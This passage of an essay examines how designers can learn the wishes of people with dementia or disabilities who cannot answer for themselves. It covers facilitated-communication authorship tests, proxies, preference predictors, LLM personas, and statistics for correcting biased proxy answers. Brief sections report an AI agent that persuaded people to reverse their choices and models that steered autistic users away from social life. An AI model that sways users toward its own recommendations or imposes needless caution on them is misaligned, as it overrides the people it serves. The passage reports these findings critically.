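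Structured observation makes interpretation more consistent because observers know what to look for. A well-established example is PAINAD, a scale for pain in advanced dementia that Victoria Warden, Ann Hurley and Ladislav Volicer published in 2003. An observer gives 0 to 2 points for each of five signs: breathing, sounds such as moaning, facial expression, body language, and how hard it is to console the person. The developers found that scores fell after people received pain medicine, as expected if the scale detects pain.

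The scale's main limit is that frightened or lonely people also moan, frown and tense up, and later research found that it often picks up distress that isn't pain. A high score means something is wrong, but staff still have to find out what. The scale can also miss pain in someone who goes quiet when hurting.

A nursing home could use a similar method to see whether a resident is more distressed on days when an assistant speaks its reminders aloud. But observation can't show whether she minds the assistant sending her daughter a record of her movements, because she may not know about it and so wouldn't react.

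Observers also miss what happens outside the places they watch. Van der Weide and colleagues observed each unit's shared living area for two three-hour sessions and deliberately did not observe intimate care. They report that residents strongly wished to live as they had before. That may well be right, but it is an interpretation that relatives and staff helped to form.

Offering a real choice gives clearer evidence. Researchers working with people who have severe and profound disabilities have long put two objects in front of someone and recorded which one the person reaches for. They repeat this for every pair and swap sides, since some people always take whatever is on the left. Suppose a resident chooses music over a talking companion in nine of ten trials. If he had no preference, he would choose one or the other at least nine times in only about 2% of such tests (22/1,024). But he can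 choose only between things he can experience there and then, which excludes most questions about privacy or future risk.

A refusal can be just as informative if people count it as an answer. Someone who keeps taking off a tracking bracelet may not want it, or it may only be too tight, and trying a looser strap would help to tell which. *Activity Preferences Among Older People With Dementia Residing in Nursing Homes* left out residents who reported no preferred activities. That is understandable in a study of preferences, but a company that did the same would learn nothing about the people who wanted none of what it offered.

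Usage logs can add to this by showing which reminders someone dismisses and which features they come back to. But the company would first have to know who was using the product, since some relatives operate it entirely on the person's behalf.

### When the helper was the author

The methods above are slow and reveal only simple preferences. Facilitated communication seemed to offer families far more. A facilitator supports the hand, wrist or arm of someone who speaks little or not at all as they point to letters. Rosemary Crossley first used it in Australia, with teenagers who had cerebral palsy, and it spread in the 1980s and 1990s to people with autism and intellectual disabilities. People whom doctors had considered severely disabled appeared to write fluent sentences. According to *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, a court let one young woman leave an institution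 after she asked, through a facilitator, to leave. In the United States, several people appeared to type accusations of sexual abuse.

Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) tested whether the person or the facilitator was doing the writing. They studied 12 people at an institution for people with autism, chosen because they were its most competent users of the method, together with nine facilitators. Each person and facilitator saw a picture of a familiar object, and the person typed its name with the facilitator's help. Sometimes both saw the same picture, and sometimes they saw different ones without knowing it.

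The person and the facilitator were each shown a picture. If the person was choosing the words, the typed word should match the picture that person saw. When the two pictures differed, the only pictures named correctly were the ones the facilitators had seen. The facilitators had been choosing the words without realising it.

In *Facilitated communication*, another experiment from 1993, Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues tested whether people just needed more practice. They gave 21 people 20 hours of training, and none showed any unexpected ability to read, write or communicate when the facilitators couldn't see or hear the questions.

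Supporters objected that such tests make people anxious, and that some people struggle to find an exact word or control their movements. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in facilitated communication*, designed a test to address these objections. They included all 11 children who regularly used the method at two Finnish schools, so that nobody could say they had picked the wrong cases. School staff considered six of the children to have normal or superior intelligence, based on what the children had typed. The children's own speech therapist ran the sessions at school with familiar helpers, and accepted misspellings and near matches.

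The typed response was correct 81 times out of 100 when the helper knew the answer, and correct or partly correct 3 times out of 190 when the helper didn't. In a reading task where the child and helper saw different words, the helper's word appeared in 35 of 72 responses. The researchers also turned the keyboard face down while the helpers had their eyes closed. Two children turned it back over, and the others kept making typing motions on the blank surface.

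In a pilot test, one boy had apparently explained why he didn't type with everyone: "I want to be sure that I will be understood right." He could write his own name with a pen, but he typed "gåujy" with a helper whose eyes were closed.

Without a helper, eight of the ten children who tried could point to every picture the researcher named. Pictures might have given them a modest way to make their own choices, but none of the 11 children in the study used pictures to express themselves. Four sometimes resisted the typing, in some cases by spitting or kicking. They may have been tired, but the resistance could also have been their clearest communication that day.

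*Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), a systematic review of the controlled experiments, found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". *Systematic Review of Facilitated Communication 2014–2018* (Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, 2018) found no new study showing that disabled people had written the messages. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association tells its members that nobody should use the method (*Facilitated Communication*, 2018). It warns of false abuse allegations and of time lost from methods that work.

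Some disabled people's organisations reject this verdict. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN) called ASHA's position disrespectful and dehumanizing, and complained that ASHA had not worked with self-advocates on it. The concern is serious, because assuming that someone has nothing to say can be as harmful as attributing words to them that aren't theirs. Some research also challenges the verdict. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* (2023), for example, argues that users shape the style of what they type. But a distinctive style is much weaker evidence of authorship than a message containing something the helper didn't know, and controlled tests have hardly ever produced such a message.

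Related methods remain popular. In the Rapid Prompting Method, an instructor uses spoken, visual and touch prompts to get someone to point to letters. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities declines to support either this method or facilitated communication in *Facilitated Communication and Rapid Prompting Method* (May 2026). It cites considerable evidence that helpers write the messages in facilitated communication. For rapid prompting, it cites a lack of evidence that the method works and a concern that helpers write those messages too. *MAHA’s treatments for autism* (Allen, 2026) describes a 28-year-old woman who types on a keyboard that her mother holds, and who wants public agencies to pay for training in assisted spelling. A test like Wheeler's could settle whether she writes her own messages, but other people's results can't.

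### Checking where an answer comes from

The facilitators were sincere, knew the children and believed that they were only helping. None of that made the messages the children's own. The same test can check anyone or anything that claims to pass on what a user wants:

1. Show the user something the helper can't see, such as a picture.
2. Show the helper a different picture, so that any influence leaves a trace.
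3. Have the user say what was in the picture, with the helper's usual support.
4. Repeat this with new pictures, and include some that both of them see, to make sure that the task isn't simply too hard.

An AI speech aid that expands a few taps into a full sentence is a helper in this sense. If a man who wants to talk about a photograph of a dog taps "dog" and "garden", the aid might produce "I miss playing with my dog in the garden." He chose the dog and the garden, but the software added that he misses the dog, and he may or may not agree. Designers can measure how often the software adds such details by giving users information it doesn't have and checking which details appear in the sentences.

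Passing the test shows that information can get from the user through the helper, but not that every later message is the user's own, especially on subjects where the helper has strong feelings. Failing it doesn't always mean that the helper is making things up, since someone with dementia may forget the picture. Letting the person keep the picture in view, hidden from the helper, would reduce that problem.

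The son in the example might tell the company, "Mum says she's fine with the alert." While he is out of the room, the company could show her two sample messages, let her choose one and leave it with her. He could ask her which one she chose and report back. If he gets this right over several rounds with different messages, he can at least relay a simple answer from her. If he doesn't, he may still know her well enough to guess what she wants, but the company should record his answer as a prediction, not as something she said.

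## Are peers, professionals or language models better stand-ins?

If a user can't answer, a company has alternatives to a relative's guess. It could ask someone with a similar but milder condition, a nurse who has looked after many such people, or an AI model told to answer as the user would. None of them would worry about the mother's walks as her son might, but they also know much less about her.

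### Peers with a milder condition

A man with mild dementia can tell designers how it feels when a machine corrects him in front of visitors. He gains nothing from monitoring other people with dementia, but he has a stake in what the product allows, because restrictions meant for people with severe dementia can end up on his phone.

People's wishes may change as their condition does. In the study of generative AI for people with cognitive impairment, one man with moderate impairment liked getting only limited information, but said he would once have been angry about it. If designers had asked him earlier to speak for people at a later stage, he would probably have asked for something he no longer wants.

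In *Proxy Design* (2023), Islind, Lundin and colleagues rejected peers for a similar reason. They were designing software for cancer survivors and considered asking patients still in treatment, but thought these patients might be unable to describe what people need after treatment ends.

Researchers have tested relatives by asking them to predict a particular person's answers, but nobody seems to have tested peers this way. The case for peers therefore depends on what they can plausibly know, which has been the subject of a long and bitter argument in autism.

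### Who speaks for autistic people who don't speak?

ASAN, a self-advocacy network run by autistic people, holds that autistic people should lead decisions about autism. In *Don't Mourn for Us*, a 1993 essay that influenced the movement, the autistic writer Jim Sinclair told parents that they were grieving for a child they had imagined, not the one they had. Many self-advocates complain that parents' organisations have put too much effort into looking for cures and making children seem less autistic.

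Parents of people with high support needs often reply that a self-advocate who can give a speech has little in common with a son who doesn't speak and injures himself. In 2019 a group of mostly such parents founded the National Council on Severe Autism. They worry that their children will lose services because of self-advocates' campaigns. For example, the Autistic Self Advocacy Network opposes large disability-only housing, while some parents think it would be the safest home for their child.

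Each side says that the other doesn't represent people who can't speak, and both are partly right. A self-advocate who describes her own life is giving a self-report, but when she speaks for a man with a severe intellectual disability whom she has never met, she is a proxy, as his mother is. She may know from experience that a humming light can hurt, or that flapping one's hands can be soothing. His mother has watched him for 25 years and knows which songs he likes, but neither woman can ask him whether she is right.

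Both also have interests of their own. The mother may be exhausted and afraid of what will happen when she dies. The self-advocate has to live with rules and attitudes that affect autistic people in general.

A dispute over electric shocks shows how much can depend on who speaks for disabled people. The Judge Rotenberg Center, a residential school in Massachusetts, gave some disabled residents skin shocks to stop them from injuring themselves or others. ASAN campaigned for a ban. Some residents' parents went to court to keep the shocks because they believed nothing else had worked for their children. The US Food and Drug Administration banned this use of the devices in 2020, but a federal appeals court overturned the ban in 2021.

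Some former residents who had received the shocks spoke out against them. They were closer peers than other autistic people, because they knew what the device felt like. A company that wants peers' advice on a door alert might likewise learn more from those who have lived with one than from those who only share the mother's diagnosis.

### Designing for Mr Hippo

Children can also be asked to design for peers, though they may have little idea what another child's life is like. In *Enabling Children to Design for Others with Expanded Proxy Design*, Metatla, Read and Horton tried to help by using toys and other substitutes for the absent child. Their three projects concerned children who had recently immigrated and spoke no English, children with and without visual impairments, and children with different temperaments.

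For the project on language, 20 British pupils aged 7 and 8 designed games for Mr Hippo, a large stuffed animal who spoke only Hippo. Some shouted at him. Others asked whether he spoke French or German, which they didn't speak themselves. The pupils had more success when they drew the instructions as a storyboard. One group showed him what to do by adding players one at a time until everyone else had joined in.

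Holding Mr Hippo's paws and guiding him through each move also worked well, but "worked" means only that the researcher or child controlling him decided he had understood. Facilitated communication had the same weakness.

When the researcher then talked about newly arrived pupils, the children saw the connection and suggested games that such a child might enjoy. The exercise seems a good way to make children notice a problem. It was a trial of the method, though, so it can't show whether a newly arrived child would have liked the games.

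### Professionals who play the user

Nurses, therapists and teachers have usually met many people with a condition, so they know which problems are common and how they tend to develop. They may also be blamed if something goes wrong, or have extra work if a product is badly designed.

Islind and colleagues worked at a rehabilitation clinic whose patients were mainly women with after-effects of cancer, such as pain, incontinence and sexual problems. Many found it hard to leave home, and the researchers thought it kinder to spare them the six workshops. Instead, nurses acted out consultations and played the patients themselves.

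The researchers report that the role-play got the design started and helped them understand patients in depth. Designers can judge whether a workshop gave them ideas, but only patients can say whether the nurses portrayed them accurately. The project could have compared the nurses' portrayals with real patients, because it also gathered data from 21 real telephone consultations and software usage logs. Its main findings are about how role-play helped the design process, not how often the nurses were right. The calls suggest that some patients could have answered a few questions by phone.

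Hamidi, Baljko and Gómez (2017), in *Using Participatory Design with Proxies with Children with Limited Communication*, checked some of what proxies told them. They built Rafigh, a device that waters living mushrooms when a child uses a therapy or learning app. The more the child uses the app, the more the mushrooms grow over the next 10 to 16 days.

Five speech and language therapists helped set the aims. The team then put prototypes in homes and a school, where adults who knew the children reported what happened. One mother said her children talked to each other more. A school psychologist noticed that the device led to conversations with pupils and teachers outside the project.

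The team also measured how long two non-speaking 13-year-old girls with cerebral palsy used one of the apps. One used it for almost twice as long with the mushrooms there as without them, and the other for three times as long. Two girls are a very small sample, and any new object might have held their attention for a while, but the figures came from the girls' own behaviour. Hamidi and colleagues warn that proxies' biases can affect their reports, and recommend checking those reports against observation and measurement wherever possible.

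Professionals do less well at predicting what an individual would choose. Shalowitz and colleagues mention several studies in which doctors predicted patients' treatment choices less accurately than relatives did. A doctor may know what a ventilator does to the body but not whether a particular patient would accept one.

Professionals may also notice mainly what concerns their own work. Metatla and colleagues describe an earlier project on classroom technology for children with sensory impairments. Teaching assistants talked about the pace of learning and academic stimulation, while the children cared more about practical matters, such as handling the lab equipment.

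### Predicting a choice from other people's choices

A patient preference predictor is a program that uses the choices of similar people to estimate which treatment a patient would choose. Suppose a man with severe Alzheimer's disease gets pneumonia and has left no instructions. As Shalowitz and colleagues describe the predictor, a doctor would enter his circumstances and characteristics such as age, sex and education. If 90% of similar people say they would refuse antibiotics in that situation, the program predicts that he would refuse them too.

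The crude rule that these researchers tested in 2007 ignored personal characteristics but matched relatives' accuracy. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first predictor built with machine learning. Its developers used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They built one version from demographic data, another from information likely to be in medical records, and a third that included more about people's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and accuracy reached 70.6%, slightly above the 68% average for relatives in the 2006 review.

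As with relatives, that figure means little unless we know how many people said yes. The comparison with partners is more informative because both predicted the same people's choices.

Some critics think such a program would fail to respect autonomy even if it were accurate. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects to treating statistics about a group as though they settled what its members prefer, since people can form and revise their own preferences. Defenders answer that a prediction doesn't have to explain a choice, so where someone was born may help predict what they want even if it didn't cause them to want it.

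The worry that reasons matter as well as results is harder to dismiss. A man might want his doctors to consider his faith and how much he loved his garden, but be appalled to learn that his postcode had changed the decision. A correct guess about what he wanted could still be disrespectful if he would have rejected the reasons for it.

Much depends on how people use the prediction. In one large survey, nearly 80% of patients would have wanted doctors or relatives to use such a prediction if it made relatives' own predictions more accurate. Most of those patients wanted their families to receive it as information. Only 7% of all the patients wanted doctors to follow it even if the family objected.

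Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a version that would use more evidence about the individual patient. They propose training a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, on material written by or about the patient. They have not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that this personalised predictor is unnecessary if someone left clear evidence of what they wanted, because relatives could read it themselves, and that without such evidence, a lifetime of shopping emails may not reveal the person's wishes. But a model might still find hints scattered across thousands of messages that no relative has time to read.

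There is some evidence that a few of a patient's own answers help a language model predict their choices. In Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 predicted 53% of patients' choices correctly after seeing five of their earlier answers and 64% after seeing ten, with little gain after that. It did better when the options differed more obviously.

Funer and Hempeler (2026) worry that enthusiasm for prediction will distract from using digital tools to help people record their wishes in advance. Recording wishes matters for the mother because she can still say what she wants. Any future predictor of preferences about door alerts would also need answers from many people with dementia. If a company trained it on caregivers' answers instead, it would predict what caregivers want.

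### An agent that learns from the person

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, asked people to train a stand-in while they could still correct it. In four workshops, 15 people aged 41 to 68 told an AI agent built on GPT-4o what mattered to them and how they would trade a longer life against pain and cost. They then considered five situations in which their heart might stop, from a treatable infection to having only weeks to live. For each one, they decided whether they wanted resuscitation, then read the agent's recommendation and reasons and said whether they agreed.

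They agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%), but it had matched their original choice in only 56 (74.7%). In the other nine agreements, it recommended the opposite and they accepted after reading its reasons. The agent may have helped them think more clearly, or it may just have been persuasive. A stand-in that can persuade people needs testing against answers they gave beforehand.

The first two situations had a better outlook than the other three. A simple rule of accepting resuscitation in those two and refusing it in the rest would have matched 53 of the 75 choices (70.7%), three fewer than the agent. Most of the agent's success could therefore have come from general patterns in what people want, and 15 participants are too few to show whether the agent added much beyond that.

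Such an agent might still be useful to people with nobody to speak for them. Six of the 15 participants could not name anyone they trusted as their proxy. Participants suggested roles including helping them clarify their values, defending their wishes in a dispute, and making decisions that a person would have to approve.

### Language models that pretend to be users

Designers can also skip the user and give a language model a persona, which is a role description such as "You are an 80-year-old woman with dementia." A model doesn't have a family member's worries, but the company using it does have something to gain. That company chooses the model, writes the persona and can run the test again if it dislikes the answer.

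Simulated respondents do well on some tasks. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method tested on 57 surveys about personal-care products. The method ranked the products by people's interest in buying them about 90% as reliably as a repeat survey of people would. The paper also cites a review of 25 studies that found mixed results.

Recent tests involving children, older people and disabled people are less encouraging. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) used reading tests taken by 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. The pupils got about 69% of answers right. Six language models told to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who might make mistakes got 96% to 99% right. Limiting how much of each text a model could use narrowed the gap. A company that tested its warnings on a simulated child might wrongly conclude that real children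 would understand them.

*Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) compared three models with survey answers from France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. In all four countries, adults under 35 were lonelier on average than people aged 65 and over. Two of the models, when playing older people, overstated loneliness by about 0.6 to 2.0 points on a scale from 3 to 9. Human proxies often make a similar mistake, rating someone's life as worse than the person does. The third model underestimated loneliness in both age groups.

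Asking a model about a group can work better than asking it to answer as a member. In France, older people scored 1.00 point lower than younger adults. GPT-5.6 Terra produced a gap of 0.23 points when it answered as respondents of each age, but 0.95 points when it estimated how each group had answered.

Chen (2026), in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, found a similar difference with blurred photographs. Fourteen models that were told they had extremely poor eyesight, but were shown clear photos, still recognised 84% to 98% of the objects, while people who saw photos with the matching blur did no better than chance. Three leading models could estimate fairly well how much blur would reduce people's accuracy, but they didn't show that reduction when playing someone with poor eyesight.

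Personas also hid differences between people. In one of Chen's comparisons, all 19 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two-line subtitles to three-line ones, but only 14 of 27 hearing English viewers did. Every persona chose two lines. In another task, the models' predictions improved when Chen showed them ten of a viewer's own choices. They then predicted the remaining choices about as well as a simple statistical method, and adding a description of the viewer didn't improve the predictions.

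### Why a model may repeat what outsiders think

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, explain why a persona might sound like an outsider. A language model learns which words tend to follow others, but its training text rarely records who wrote it. A blind woman who writes about immigration usually has no reason to mention that she is blind. Phrases like "a blind person" are more likely to appear in writing about blind people, much of it by people who can see, so the model draws on that writing when a prompt mentions blindness.

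A made-up calculation shows the effect. Suppose people with dementia write 10% of the passages about what people with dementia want, and relatives and professionals write the rest. If 80% of the passages by people with dementia favour going out without an alert, but only 30% of the others do, a model that reproduced the mixture would favour it

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 30% = 35%

of the time. If the model always gave the more common answer, it would never favour going out without an alert. Most of the people with dementia who had written about it would disappear from its answers.

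Wang and colleagues compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people, some of whom wrote about their own identity group while others imitated a group they didn't belong to. In 18 of 24 comparisons on questions about life with a particular identity, the models' answers as a person with impaired vision were closer to outsiders' imitations than to answers from people with impaired vision. One answer given as such a person, to a question about immigration, mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. The researchers make no claim about models trained in other ways, such as with human feedback or on text labelled with its author's identity, so newer models may do better.

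Still, a more recent study of autism, *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026), had similar results. It found that models from May 2025 agreed with more myths about autism than a sample of people did, and were least accurate about autistic people's social and emotional lives. The paper notes that the literature has often marginalised autistic people's own accounts of these subjects.

In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models for advice on everyday decisions, with and without mentioning that the user was autistic. Across 345,000 responses, mentioning autism made the models more likely to recommend avoiding social events, confrontations, new experiences and romance. A model's advice can therefore lean toward caution even though an accident would have no consequences for the model.

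Developers don't always ask the right people to check a simulation. In *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026), 14 people with experience of dementia care rated a simulated patient's behaviour as moderately to highly plausible. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined personas of people with Down syndrome through interviews with 10 caregivers and health professionals. These experts can spot behaviour they have never seen, but they may approve of a persona because it matches their own assumptions. Similarly, if a model's output matches a son's account of his parent, a company shouldn't treat it as a second opinion, because the model may have learned from thousands of other sons and daughters.

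*NeuroDivSim* (2026) describes a more modest use of simulation, which helps designers examine how their assumptions about cognitive diversity affect a fixed task but doesn't speak as a neurodivergent person. Designers can see and edit those assumptions, but they still need real users to tell them whether the assumptions are right.

### Which stand-in for which question?

The best stand-in depends on what the company wants to know:

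| Question | Whom or what to ask | What the answer can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| What might people with this condition find humiliating, confusing or useful? | Peers, preferably ones who have used a similar product | What this person wants, especially if the condition is more severe |
| How does the condition usually progress, and what are the risks? | Professionals | Which risks this person would accept |
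| What does this person enjoy, avoid or find upsetting? | Relatives and care staff who see the person often | How the person feels about things they have never seen the person experience |
| What do most people in this situation choose? | A statistical predictor built from users' own answers | Whether this person is an exception |
| What problems might we have overlooked? | A language model, asked for possibilities rather than told to be the user | Whether real users have those problems |

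When a nursing home resident can't answer questions, the company might ask a language model what could go wrong with spoken reminders, then ask people with milder dementia which of those problems they have had. A nurse could say whether the resident hears well enough, and his daughter could say whether sudden voices have always startled him. None of them can say whether he likes the reminders, but staff could play him a few and watch how he reacts.

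## How much should a proxy's answer count, and can it be corrected?

Suppose the company wants to know how its users with dementia rate their lives, on average, after a year with the assistant. Ten users answer for themselves, and 40 relatives answer for users who didn't. If the relatives give their own views, averaging all 50 answers will probably be less accurate than averaging only the users' 10.

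### A rule for combining the answers

The ten users are only a sample, so their average will miss the average for all users by some random amount. The relatives' average has random error too, but it also has a bias, because relatives tend to give lower ratings than users do. Call the variance of the users' average V_s, the variance of the proxies' average V_p, and the bias b. The company gives the users' average a weight w, between 0 and 1, and gives the proxies' average the rest:

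estimate = w × users' average + (1 − w) × proxies' average

Only the proxies' part carries the bias, so the estimate has a bias of (1 − w) × b. If the two sets of errors are independent, the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) is

error = w² × V_s + (1 − w)² × (V_p + b²)

Raising w increases the first term and shrinks the second. The total is lowest where the two effects balance, at w × V_s = (1 − w) × (V_p + b²). Solving for w gives the best weight on users:

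w = (V_p + b²) / (V_s + V_p + b²)

The same rule appears in survey research. Sen and Lahiri's *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) credits it to Elliott and Haviland's *Use of a web-based convenience sample to supplement a probability sample* (2007). In their case, the sound answers come from a random sample of the public and the biased ones from a web survey of volunteers.

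For example, if the users' own answers are the standard and the scores are scaled so that users' and proxies' answers each have a standard deviation of 1, then V_s is 1/10 and V_p is 1/40. We can use 0.532 for b, the gap that Engel and colleagues found for own-view questions.

| Method | Weight on users | Error | Equivalent number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average all 50 answers | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5 |
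| Use the ten users only | 1.00 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Use the best weight | 0.75 | 0.075 | 13 |

The last column uses the fact that an average of n users' answers has an error of 1/n. Pooling by headcount adds as much error as losing half of the users' answers.

Asking more relatives would not help much. Their random error shrinks as the company adds them, but the squared bias stays at 0.283, which equals the squared error expected from asking about 3.5 users (1/0.283). So no number of relatives giving their own views can be more accurate than four users. If the relatives predict the users' answers instead, and the bias is 0.25 (0.0625 squared), the limit rises to 16 users.

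| Number of proxies | Worth in users, own view (b = 0.532) | Worth in users, prediction (b = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| 40 | 3.2 | 11.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 15.7 |
| Unlimited | 3.5 | 16 |

With the best weight, these values add to the number of users, so ten users and 40 own-view proxies are worth about 13 users. Interviewing an eleventh user would therefore help more than any number of extra relatives giving their own views.

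For prediction questions, however, the bias is 0.25, and even averaging all 50 answers gives an error of 0.06, which is lower than the error from the ten users alone. But given the confidence interval around that bias, the limit could be anywhere from about 7 to 74 users. Nobody knows the bias for questions about alerts or payments.

Elliott and Haviland are stricter about biased data. They conclude that a convenience sample is a practical supplement only if its remaining bias is no more than 0.1 standard deviations. Both gaps used here are larger. But they were considering surveys with thousands of good answers, and a company with ten users has much more to gain from a flawed source.

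A large sample can make bias harder to notice. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, give an example of 3 million volunteers from a population of 300 million. If the correlation between volunteering and the answer is only 0.005, the estimate from those 3 million is about as accurate as one from 400 people chosen at random. A company with 50,000 caregiver ratings could likewise overestimate how accurately they reflect what its users want.

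### Subtracting the bias

If the company knew the relatives' bias exactly, it could remove the bias before combining the two averages. Sen and Lahiri show that this always beats leaving it in. In the example, the error would fall to 0.02, as if all 50 people were users.

To estimate the relatives' bias, the company needs separate pairs of users and relatives, in which both answer the same question about the same person. It can't use the difference between its ten users and its 40 relatives, because correcting the relatives' average by that difference only turns it into the users' average.

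Suppose it finds ten dyads, and the correlation between the two answers is 0.5. The difference within a dyad then has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the average difference over ten dyads has a variance of 0.1. The correction adds this uncertainty to the relatives' average:

- error of the corrected proxies' average = 0.025 + 0.1 = 0.125
- error after combining it with the ten users = (0.1 × 0.125) / (0.1 + 0.125) ≈ 0.056

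That is better than the 0.075 from weighting alone. But each dyad also includes a user's own answer. If those users belong to the group the company is studying, it now has answers from 20 users, and their plain average has an error of 0.05. The company would then do better to ignore the relatives' answers than to correct them this way. Using the dyads' gap to correct relatives' answers makes more sense when the dyads come from a different group, such as users in another country, whose average rating may differ but whose relatives probably misjudge them by a similar amount.

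Correcting a small bias can also make the estimate worse. With a bias of 0.25, the best weighting without correction has an error of 0.047, compared with 0.056 after a correction based on ten dyads. In this example, the company would need more than 16 dyads for subtracting such a small bias to reduce the error.

Regression uses the dyads more efficiently. Instead of moving every proxy's answer by the same amount, it estimates how far users' answers rise when proxies' answers rise. Suppose users rate their lives at 7 out of 10 on average and relatives rate them at 6, both with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5. If a son gives his mother's life a 4, subtraction moves this to 5. Regression predicts

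7 + 0.5 × (4 − 6) = 6

because a relative's unusually low rating is partly a sign of a gloomy relative. The prediction would typically miss by about 1.7 points, so it is still a poor substitute for asking her.

For the group average, regression on the ten dyads, with the other ten users and 40 relatives included, reduces the error to about 0.044, slightly below the 0.05 from 20 users alone. The 50 relatives' answers add about as much as two or three more users would, or less than one if the correlation were only 0.31. Engel and colleagues' pooled agreement coefficient of 0.3 suggests that a low correlation is realistic, although part of the disagreement it measures may be the gap itself.

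### When the bias isn't the same everywhere

All these corrections assume that the bias in one place matches the bias in another, but it often doesn't, even within one study. Jacinto, Rodrigues and colleagues (2023), in *Quality of Life in Individuals with Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities*, compared self-reports with reports from family members or staff. The average gap was 1.24 points for emotional well-being but only 0.28 for material well-being. The study's percentages imply just 21 participants, so some of that variation is probably chance.

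A much larger study, *Differences in proxy-reported and patient-reported outcomes*, matched people in Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, who answered for themselves with similar people whose proxies answered. Proxies reported trouble seeing about as often as people answering for themselves did (a ratio of 1.01), but they reported difficulty managing money 3.83 times as often. The matching may have missed real differences, since someone who struggles with money is more likely to have a relative answer the survey. Even so, the company shouldn't use a gap it measured on one topic to correct the son's answer about payments.

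For own-view questions, Engel and colleagues found that the gap also grew with severity, from 0.389 in mild dementia to 0.736 in moderate and 1.277 in severe dementia, though the last figure comes from only four observations. If the company used the gap measured in mild dementia to correct answers about people with severe dementia, a bias of about 0.89 would remain. However many of those corrected answers it collected, they would be worth less than answers from two users.

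A correction can also go in the wrong direction. In three observations on mild dementia, relatives and other proxies who predicted the person's answers guessed too high by an average of 0.085, though that could easily be chance. Raising their answers by the overall 0.25 would move them further from the users' own. The kind of proxy seems to matter less, since the gap when carers gave their own view was 0.556 for family carers and 0.446 for professional carers.

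The gap between self-reports and proxy reports can change over time, even for a physical fact such as weight. *A procedure to correct proxy-reported weight in the National Health Interview Survey* describes a long-running US survey in which many people reported the height and weight of someone else in their household. In the late 1970s, the average body mass index was about the same in self-reports and proxy reports. By 1996 it was 26.0 in self-reports and 25.3 in proxy reports, and the difference was larger for women. A correction based on the late-1970s data would have been nearly useless by 1996.

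*Proxy-report in individuals with intellectual disability* (2022) reviewed 50 studies and found mixed agreement between self-reports and proxy reports, so there isn't an obvious starting figure for weighting or correcting a proxy's answers in this group.

Smith and colleagues built a table that converts carers' scores into self-report scores on DEMQOL, a dementia questionnaire whose proxy version asks carers to predict the person's answers. They analysed answers from 1,434 patients and 1,030 carers at 78 memory clinics and found that both versions could share a single scale. For example, a carer's score of 50 on the proxy version corresponds to 40 on the self-report version, which has fewer questions.

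This makes scores from the two versions comparable, and it lets researchers follow someone who can answer at first but later can't. But it doesn't seem to remove bias in the sense used here, because a carer who sees the person's life as worse than the person does will still place it lower on the shared scale. Smith and colleagues also tested the table mostly on people with mild problems, about half of whom later received a dementia diagnosis, and they don't know whether the table works in severe dementia. Any correction based on dyads has a similar limit, because both members have to answer.

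### Treating the user's answer as missing data

More generally, statisticians can treat any absent answer as missing data and fill it in from other information, such as the person's age, diagnosis, earlier answers and a proxy's report. They usually fill each gap several times with slightly different values, so that the final result reflects the uncertainty. The method works if the answers are "missing at random", meaning that people who didn't answer would have answered much like those who did, after accounting for the known information.

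A proxy's report is useful here only if it tracks the person's own answer reasonably well. Jackson, White and Leese (2010), in *How much can we learn about missing data?*, used carers' ratings to help account for missing quality-of-life scores in a trial of a therapy for 409 people with schizophrenia. At the end, 42 people had no score, but carers had rated 19 of them. Among patients with both ratings, the correlation between the patient's and the carer's was only 0.31, and adding the carers' ratings moved the estimated effect of the therapy from −0.33 to −0.30 points. The researchers concluded that the carers' ratings had not helped.

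The researchers learned more from how hard people had been to interview. Average scores were about 41 or 42 for patients interviewed at the first attempt and between 36 and 37 for those who needed more than three attempts. The trend could be due to chance, but it gives some idea of what the unreachable patients might have said. The company could keep a similar record of how much help each user needed to answer. If users who needed pictures and a second visit rate their lives differently from those who answered at once, users who couldn't answer at all may differ even more.

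Researchers can also use late answers to test methods for filling in missing ones. Fielding, Fayers and colleagues (2008), in *Simple imputation methods were inadequate for missing not at random*, studied a trial in which reminders recovered about half of the missing questionnaires. They treated these late answers as missing, filled them in with simple methods, and compared the results with the real answers. The simple methods were inadequate, and the answers did not appear to be missing at random.

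If nobody can measure the bias, researchers should report a range of estimates. Jackson and colleagues estimated the therapy's effect under several assumptions about the missing patients, including that they were doing about 9 points worse than the other patients in one or both groups. The estimates ran from −1.53 to 0.25 points. The trial's investigators had decided in advance that an effect of 6 points would matter, so the missing answers made no practical difference.

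The company could do the same with the door alert. Suppose 60% of its users can answer, and 75% of them want the alert off. The other 40% can't answer, and their relatives predict that 40% of these users would want it off.

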